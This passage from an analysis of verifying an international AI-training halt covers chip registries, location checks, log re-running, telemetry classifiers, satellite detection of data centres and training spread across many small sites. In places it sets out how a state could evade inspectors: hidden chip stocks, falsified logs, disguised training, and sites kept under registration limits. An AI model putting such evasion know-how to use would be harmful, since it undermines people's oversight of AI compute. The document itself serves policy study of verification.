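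### Registries

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. This needs no new technology. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was a small private version, and it revealed the gap of 50,000 chips.

No international chip registry exists, but governments have begun to collect some of the information one would need. Exporters who use the exemption for American companies in the five higher-risk countries must report who receives the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

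A registry is most reliable if it starts at the factory. For chips already sold, officials would have to reconstruct it from sales records, customs data and owners' declarations, and visit sites to compare serial numbers. These visits can fail. One broker in Epoch AI's list handled a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

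### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors could find out remotely roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip answers, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can't be farther away than

300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

The division by two allows for the return journey. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Nothing can make a chip look nearer than it is, but real networks are slower than light in a vacuum and can make it look farther away, so inspectors would need servers fairly close to the chips.

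Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key to prove that they came from the right chip, so the check's reliability depends on how well that key is protected. Newer AI chips have some of the necessary security features. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that used these features and planned to let customers choose whether to install it, starting with its Blackwell generation. According to Global News, Senate bills that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips were still proposals in November 2026.

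In the Megaspeed case, location checks could have shown within hours whether the 50,000 missing chips were still responding from Malaysia. They would not have helped with renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

Location checks also can't locate a chip that never responds. If 1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 stopped responding in a year because of faults, repairs and network trouble, inspectors would have to trace 200,000 H100e, twenty times the smallest hidden stock that MIRI expects.

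### Time-limited licences

A stronger measure would let each chip run for a set period, say three months, and then make it shut down or slow down until it received a new digital licence. A smuggled chip would stop working without anyone having to find it.

No AI chip in wide use is known to work this way. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no "kill switches" and should not have them, because hackers or hostile governments might learn to use them. Customers outside the United States would also have to trust whoever issued the licences.

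Chips that people already own are the larger difficulty for a halt, because engineers can't add a secure lock to them. They could send out a software update, but an owner who was hiding chips would not install it. Locks and built-in location checks would therefore cover only new chips. Mandatory locks on every chip made from 2027 would still leave tens of millions of H100e of older chips without them.

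### Rewards for informers

Large smuggling operations involve many people, including salespeople, freight agents, brokers and the technicians who install the servers. Many of them talk, as reporters who found Chinese sellers discovered. In 2025, senators proposed a reward scheme for chip smuggling that would pay informers a share of the fines their evidence produced. Such a scheme requires no changes to the chips, so it would work for old ones as well as new ones.

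Rewards should work best against commercial smugglers, whose staff work for money and often live where American officials can protect them. Rewards would probably be less effective against a state project with a small, carefully chosen staff whose families remain in the country. MIRI's offer of asylum is meant for such people, but they would have to leave the country first.

### What a hidden stock could do

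None of these remedies would find every chip, and the number missed matters a great deal. MIRI's range is 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100e would pass the treaty's limit in about three days (1.2 days on the drafters' faster assumptions). The table adds larger stocks, and each figure assumes that all the chips work on one task.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Where the number comes from | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Total in one year (FLOP) |
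|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MIRI's lowest guess | 3 days | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 290,000 | Low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 2.4 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 500,000 | MIRI's highest guess | 1.4 hours | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median | 1.1 hours | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.6 million | High end of Epoch AI's estimate | 26 minutes | 2 × 10²⁸ |

A covert project could exceed the treaty's limit with any stock in this table. The size of the stock determines how close the project could get to the strongest existing models, whose training compute David Sacks put near 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. A run of that size would take eight years with 10,000 H100e and two months with 500,000. If only 10,000 went undetected, the project would be far behind, at least until training methods improved, but with 500,000 it could train several such models a year while everyone else had stopped.

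Hidden stocks would be less useful than the table suggests, because the chips would rarely be in one place. Smugglers sell to many separate companies and institutes in China, so someone would have to gather the chips and connect them, which a government could order more easily than a private group could. Servers holding 500,000 H100s would also draw about 640 megawatts before cooling, which would make the building hard to hide.

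Small orders still matter. An order of 2,000 H100s, like the one in the *New York Times* report, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, and an order of 300 would take a little over three months.

To miss no more than 500,000 of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, inspectors would have to account for 97.5% of them. A limit of 10,000 would require 99.95%. The required percentage rises as the stock grows, because the harm depends on the number of missing chips and not on their share. If the world had 50 million H100e, inspectors would have to account for 99% of them to miss no more than 500,000. This accuracy would be hard to reach. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers moved about 3% of the world's stock into one country while the American government was trying to stop them.

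Wear would eventually help the inspectors. Suppose that a quarter of the hidden chips failed each year and the project could not replace them. Starting with 10,000 H100e, the most it could ever compute would be

1.25 × 10²⁶ × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 1.25 × 10²⁶ × 4 = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

so it would never finish a run of 10²⁷. If only a tenth failed each year, it would get there in the sixteenth year. Reliable failure rates would therefore be valuable to anyone designing a treaty, and MIRI knows of none.

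Wear would do almost nothing to stop a project with a large stock of chips, because it would finish training before many of them failed. If the project had 500,000 H100e and a quarter failed each year, it would lose about 4% of them during a two-month training run. After ten years it would still have about 28,000 H100e, nearly three times MIRI's lowest guess for the number missed at the start.

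## Monitoring large training runs in declared and hidden data centres

Inspectors who have registered the AI chips they found in a country still need to know what those chips are computing, and they have to keep looking for any they missed. In a declared data centre, they can ask for records, attach instruments and question the staff. They have to detect an undeclared data centre from outside or learn about it from someone who knows it exists.

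Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

1. The operator's records of what its chips did are accurate.
2. The recorded work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no large job that is missing from the records.
4. The country has no large collection of undeclared chips.

A cheat will break the rules wherever inspectors are least likely to detect it. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% in hidden ones, a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre.

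Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, nine times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The methods might therefore miss smaller training runs that the treaty would also forbid.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose a data centre logs its jobs, and for each training run the operator records the code and data and saves a copy of the unfinished model at regular intervals. An inspector picks a log entry at random, loads the copy saved at its start, reruns the code on the same data and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two may differ slightly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. A large difference means the chips did not do the work in the log.

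The sample can be small, because a large training run fills many entries. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 700,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If each entry covers 1,000 chips for an hour, an operator would have to falsify about 700 entries to hide a run of that size. When inspectors re-run a share p of all entries and k of the entries are false, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is

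1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False entries | Chance of catching one if inspectors re-run 0.1% | Chance if they re-run 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 700 (a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP) | 50% | 99.9% |
| 7,000 (a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP) | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Inspectors will probably detect cheating if an operator does it hundreds of times, though probably not if it happens only once. The table is based on the assumption that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If re-running worked only half the time, at random, checking 1% of entries would still give a 97% chance of exposing at least one of the 700 false ones. However, a forgery technique that worked every time would defeat the check no matter how many entries the inspectors re-ran. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the problems still to be solved.

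Re-running 1% of the work of 100,000 chips would take about 1,000 similar chips, which is affordable. Finding a place to put them is harder. The operator will not hand over its code and models unless it is sure they can't leak, and the inspectors need to be sure that nobody has tampered with the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computers in an inner room while the inspected country guards the outer one and limits what leaves to little more than a verdict on each job. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

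### Work that the operator leaves out of the log

Sampling the log can't reveal a job that the operator never entered. Inspectors would therefore add up the logged work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period, a method called compute accounting. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about a tenth of them. Inspectors should notice a gap that large. The same run spread over a year would use less than 1% of the chips' time. If inspectors could account for 95% of the year's chip-hours, the remaining 5% would be enough for six such runs.

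Unlogged work could also make the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow or make the chips use more electricity than those jobs need. In tests on Nvidia A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a cheat could hide computation equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity if inspectors had only a power meter. Inspectors who could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions could reduce the limit to about 6%.

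Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by requiring slow network links, which hamper training far more than inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links only inside each group. At 40% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. The restriction would be less effective against training methods that need little communication.

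### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

AI chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and similar measurements, collectively called telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings are enough to tell when a chip is training a model. They took nine readings, one second apart, from nine types of Nvidia chip as the chips ran 162 different jobs, some of them many times. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate training from everything else.

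The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. They sorted the disguises into 20 families and withheld each family in turn from the classifier's examples, to simulate an inspector encountering a new kind of disguise. Its average accuracy on these unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%. On the hardest cases its accuracy was much lower, ranging from 87% down to 43%, which is worse than a coin toss.

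Random re-running has more chances to catch a training run the longer it lasts, but the classifier doesn't necessarily, because a disguise that works in the first hour may work in every later hour too. The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of other jobs as training, so a data centre that ran 10,000 such jobs a month would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors could still use the alarms to choose which log entries to re-run first.

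Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, so their results may not hold for a cluster of thousands. They also tested only whether a job was training, whereas the draft treaty permits small training runs and would require inspectors to estimate a run's size. The method works only if nobody can falsify the readings. A cloud company could use it on customers, who don't control the machines they rent, but a government that owns its machines could alter the readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware.

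### Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can learn a lot about data centres that nobody is trying to hide. According to its *Methodology*, researchers get their first leads from news reports, company announcements and social media. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

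They estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and measuring the fans. From this they calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, then infer the site's power supply and number of chips. Where they had another figure, their estimates were 77% to 118% of it. They also use building and air-quality permits, and sometimes thermal images from drones, which can show whether a data centre is running.

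By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks construction by satellite but sells its results to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

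A government has better satellites and more staff than Epoch AI, so it could probably find a larger share. But much of Epoch AI's information comes from companies that publicise their projects and local governments that publish permits, and a covert project would try to avoid both. Epoch AI also says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even some large buildings are hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

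*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks how small a data centre can be before these methods fail. It assumes that each H100e needs about a kilowatt.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer could see from above | What electricity records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | A very large cooling system, which would be difficult to conceal | A load that few other customers match |
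| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | A large, steady load, but one that some factories, cryptocurrency mines and hospitals share |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hotels and supermarkets | One of possibly thousands of data centres of similar size |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | A load similar to those of millions of businesses |

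They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts if nobody has concealed them. This conclusion rests on a single study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But satellites detect buildings and heat rather than computation, so as chips do more work per watt, a site just below 10 megawatts will hold more H100e.

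Satellites need no permission from the country they observe. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and inspectors would depend on its utilities for electricity records. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share these records fairly readily because the records are less sensitive than other intelligence. They say inspectors could then visit any site with unusually high consumption. A government hiding a data centre would have reason to falsify the records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

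Sales records can help inspectors find a hidden data centre even if the building looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is twice MIRI's highest guess for the number that verification would miss. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, but inspectors can then question the owner. Suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could provide similar leads.

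Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider the top of that range hard to hide. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁷ in less than ten months, so inspectors would need to notice such a site while it was being built.

Some analysts have suggested that governments could hide data centres underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy these would be to detect, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that leading models require. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building them. If a government hired one of these companies, more people would know about the hidden data centre.

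Inspectors can settle doubts about a particular site, but they first need a reason to go there. They could also compare a declared data centre with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, an idea Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections.

### Informers, interviews and intelligence

Developers need many people to produce a leading model, and any of them might disclose the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3, and 1,254 on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as construction and maintenance workers.

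If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the formula for sampling log entries gives about a 95% chance that at least one would. With 30 people, the chance would be about 26%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch all of them closely. A secret project might also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

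Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer can't easily prevent them from reporting. Employees could also read some of their employer's statements to the inspectors, since they can't report a false statement they have never seen. Rewards and anonymity would encourage them to come forward. Inspectors could also interview staff who didn't intend to reveal anything and look for contradictions in their accounts.

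These programmes need the inspected government's cooperation to work well, but intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without it. Their findings are harder to use in an international agreement because other countries may be unable to check them, and an agency may not want to reveal how it got them.

### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims on its own. They treat satellite images, visits to suspicious sites and public information as supplements because a determined state could evade them.

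| Layer | How it would work | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Basic features exist; a version secure against a state is a proposal | Attackers have often broken similar features, and owners might have to replace flawed chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Proposal, with some research under way | The strongest versions need redesigned networking equipment |
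| Analogue sensors with re-running | Inspectors measure power or other physical signals and re-run a sample of jobs | Laboratory tests | The measurements are imprecise, and both sides must trust the equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | In use in other fields | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | In use in other fields | Some people lie well |
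| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | Other countries can't easily check the results |

Several layers of monitoring are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss the same violation 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but if one weakness defeated all of them, they would miss it 30% of the time. For instance, fear of punishment could stop someone from reporting a violation and also make them lie about it in an interview.

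The layers are also less independent when inspectors are looking for hidden data centres. Inspectors can't attach network taps or power sensors to chips they haven't found. The technical layers deal with hidden chips through factory tracking and built-in locks, which work best for new chips. If a government hid older chips before an agreement began, inspectors would have to rely mainly on people and intelligence agencies, with some help from satellites. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three personnel-based layers are.

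### How long the preparation would take

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Satellite images, electricity records and intelligence agencies already exist. Telemetry classifiers and power measurements have worked in experiments but are not ready for use in policing a government. Computing facilities that rival states both trust, complete logs that a chip's owner can't falsify, and server cases that reliably resist tampering are still proposals.

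Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The problem is especially severe for security features inside chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security devices that had a high security certification. Replacing four million H100s with a similar flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate monitoring devices that owners could add to chips they already have.

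*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more definite timetable. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install monitoring hardware in data centres and create a facility, checked by both sides, where inspectors could test an operator's claims without learning its secrets. The estimate allows for fast improvement in training methods and for developers who spread training over many small data centres.

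Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of add-on monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari reports estimates of one and a half to four years to develop the most important hardware mechanisms, and another four years to bring them into wide enough use for states to rely on them. This total of five and a half to eight years includes widespread installation, whereas Scher and Thiergart's estimate is for a working device. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might require a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

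These estimates come from a small group of specialists who often work together. Contributors to the Oxford report include one of Baker's co-authors, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, and Onni Aarne, whose earlier work is the source of Ansari's development times. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

Spending in 2024 and 2025 was also far below what "serious effort" suggests. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of monitoring device, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. If a halt began before the devices were ready, it would have to rely on inspectors with unusually free access or, as a fallback, on keeping the chips switched off.

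## Training spread over many small sites

The methods for finding hidden data centres work best on large ones, so a covert project could divide a training run among many sites, each below the 16 H100e at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. Developers have shown that training over ordinary internet connections works on a modest scale. It is less clear how large such a run could become before its cost or the number of people involved led to its detection.

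### Why developers use a single cluster

A developer trains a large model in hundreds of thousands of steps. Groups of chips usually hold identical copies of the model, and each group processes different text in each step. The group then calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would have reduced its errors on that text. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before the next step begins. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so groups training a large model exchange hundreds of billions of numbers in each step.

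Data centres have special networks for the data exchanges that training requires. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put their speed at tens of gigabytes a second between servers and ten times that within a server. A home internet connection is about a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days over a typical home connection. Training took some 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

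### Training with fewer exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train its own copy for many steps before contacting the others. If M sites start from the same weights and each trains for H steps, the average change is

(1/M) × the sum over all sites of (the site's new weights − the starting weights).

The method moves the shared weights in the direction of this average, carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back to every site for the next H steps. With eight sites, the model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, and the sites communicated 500 times less.

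In the DeepSeek example, that would still leave about ten years of waiting. Later methods therefore also shorten the messages, by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. They also transmit parts of the model in turn while training continues.

Google's latest version removes the need for sites to wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips. They wanted to stop one broken chip from holding up a whole data centre, but the method also matters to inspectors. A single run can mix chips of different generations, so old unregistered chips remain useful for longer. A run can also continue after losing a group, so closing one site would not end it.

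As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and up to 20 contributors took part in each round. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

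The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests and lower on the other five. Meta trained Llama 2 in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, but that was in 2023, and the two developers used different data, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the slow connections reduced the model's quality. Each contributor supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100e, so the draft treaty would have required all of them to register.

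A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections in July 2025. The parameter count alone doesn't show how much computation the run used.

Other projects have involved more participants but much less computation. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. They split the model among the machines instead of giving each one a full copy, and achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with H100s. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), which is a twentieth of Covenant's total.

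Covenant's run was just under half the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 2,000 times smaller than the 10²⁷ FLOP David Sacks gave for leading models in late 2026. Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up with leading models in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips.

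A government could buy the chips instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who pool chips over the internet from large companies that link several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run of the large-company kind, using a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. Inspectors would see all twelve of those sites. A covert project would need to use the volunteers' methods with a budget closer to a large company's.

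### What it would cost to stay below the registration limit

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a model to test his institute's draft. He assumed that every site stays within 16 H100e, has an ordinary internet connection and can run for up to two years. The first column of the table gives the computation left after deducting the losses from spreading it across sites. The last column gives the computation that one cluster would need to produce an equally good model in the most efficient way.

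| Computation reached (FLOP) | Comparable rule or model | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(The first row's adjusted figure exceeds 10²⁴ because two sites slightly overshoot the target.)

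The first tenfold increase in computation multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second multiplies it by more than 120. The cost rises this steeply partly because copies of a model diverge as they train on different text. Rahman compares them to walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between. Averaging more copies wastes more computation. This waste is the largest loss in most of his examples, and in the worst one it leaves only 15% of the computation useful.

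Small sites also have little memory. If each site holds a whole copy of the model, the model has to be fairly small, so a project with a lot of computing power has to train it on far more text than is efficient. Sites can split a larger model between them, but then they have to exchange intermediate results in compressed form, which makes training less accurate. In the 10²⁶ example, the model is trained on about 50 times as much text as is ideal for its size.

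The quality-adjusted column corrects for this mismatch. The $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-arranged computation, which is roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Its chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the adjusted figure is around 8% of the actual computation. Rahman thinks the correction is too large when the mismatch is moderate, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

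At 40% utilisation, about 830 H100s in one place could perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. At Rahman's prices they would cost around $40 million, far less than the billions needed for thousands of tiny sites. A project would therefore choose the tiny sites only if inspectors had already made a hidden cluster of several hundred chips too risky. Inspectors are not close to doing that now, since a site of 1,000 H100e looks like thousands of other buildings.

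Current European and Californian rules don't force anyone to spread training over many sites either, because neither requires owners to register clusters. The $31 million and $3.8 billion figures are what evasion would cost if those thresholds came with a registration rule as strict as the treaty's, which is roughly what Rahman recommends.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The lowest-cost estimate is also the most reliable, because it assumes only two copies of a model, well within what researchers have tested. By the drafters' own figures, one unregistered site could reach the treaty's training limit in two years without distributed training.

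The 10²⁶ estimate is much less certain. Rahman based his efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. A less favourable assumption about compressing intermediate results would roughly halve the quality-adjusted computation of a 2,000-site network. He also assumes that the project has enough good text. At this scale, it would need tens of trillions of unrepeated tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web.

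The two-year limit depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving. A long run stops being worthwhile when a competitor could start later, with better chips and methods, and finish first. The formula Rahman uses for the longest sensible run is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three rates are the yearly growth of hardware performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending. At present rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming that a treaty has slowed hardware improvement to 6% a year, software to 50% and spending to 3%. In other words, he assumes that the treaty's limits on research largely work.

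His figures don't support his claim that his configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. A network that only just reaches a threshold in two years would do a quarter of the work in six months, so the project would need at least four times as many chips to reach it in that time.

Better methods could make evasion easier than he estimates. He has already raised the compression of updates in his model from 16-fold to 150-fold, after Covenant achieved 146-fold with little loss of quality. *SPICE* (2026), a paper from November, reports a way to limit the loss of quality as the number of copies grows, the main source of waste in his model. Legal thresholds also count every operation, useful or not, so a project would cross them with less hardware than the table suggests.

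### What would expose a dispersed project

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends four. The ratings are his judgement and not the result of tests.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for informers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
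| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

He doesn't rate any of them highly against a state.

Earlier proposals defined a cluster by its computing speed alone, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit while holding a large model. MIRI has added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit. Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model one unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A project would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and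 a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay well below the memory limit.

However, the cheapest arrangements he found for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ already comply with the limit, so it would raise the cost of medium-sized runs but leave his smallest and largest estimates unchanged.

More sites mean more people who might talk. Someone has to buy and install the equipment, pay for the premises and make repairs, whereas a single secure building needs a much smaller team. If each site added just one person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 3% with 34 sites and 99% with 4,706. A state could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff, which helps explain why Rahman gives informers a low rating against states. The US Senate has passed the 2025 bill on rewards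 for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorised training.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues more confidently that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all its technicians quiet. Rahman's later estimates are lower, at fewer than 5,000 sites for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and a few dozen for 10²⁵, so MIRI's argument is much weaker for the smaller runs.

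Smaller purchases are also harder to detect. Banks, auditors and suppliers in a market economy would probably notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips with no visible use for them, but they might not notice it spending $1.6 million. A government could hide much larger sums in its own budget.

Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there that led to others. They would need such leads because the draft treaty allows only 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. Newer training methods allow a training run to continue after individual sites are lost, so Rahman advises inspectors to act against the whole suspected network at once.

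Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. They had considered exempting small data centres from monitoring, but warned that sites of about 5,000 chips could combine for a large run. Rahman's sites are hundreds of times smaller. Tracking chips should still work against the largest dispersed projects, because these projects waste so much computation that they need many chips. The 10²⁶ network would use about 75,000 H100e, whereas the 10²⁵ network would use about 540. Even at MIRI's lowest guess of 10,000 H100e, the hidden stock would be enough for 18 of the smaller networks.

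## Falling compute requirements and limits on research

The number of chips a hidden project needs, whether they are in one building or thousands, depends on how much computation its goal takes. That amount has been falling quickly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data seems to account for a large part of it.

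If a model trained this year with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year, training has become three times as efficient. A developer can then match the old model with a third of the computation, or build a better model with the same computation as before. Leading companies mostly build better models. A project that must stay under a legal limit or make do with hidden chips depends on the reduction in computation needed to match older models.

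### Estimates of the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds a year. They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models, relating how well each predicted text to its size, training data and date. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

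A simpler method is to pick a test score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and measure how fast that compute falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall each year. Giving more weight to the levels with better data raised the estimate to about 60-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used both methods and found a yearly fall of about 6-fold with the first and 10-fold with the second.

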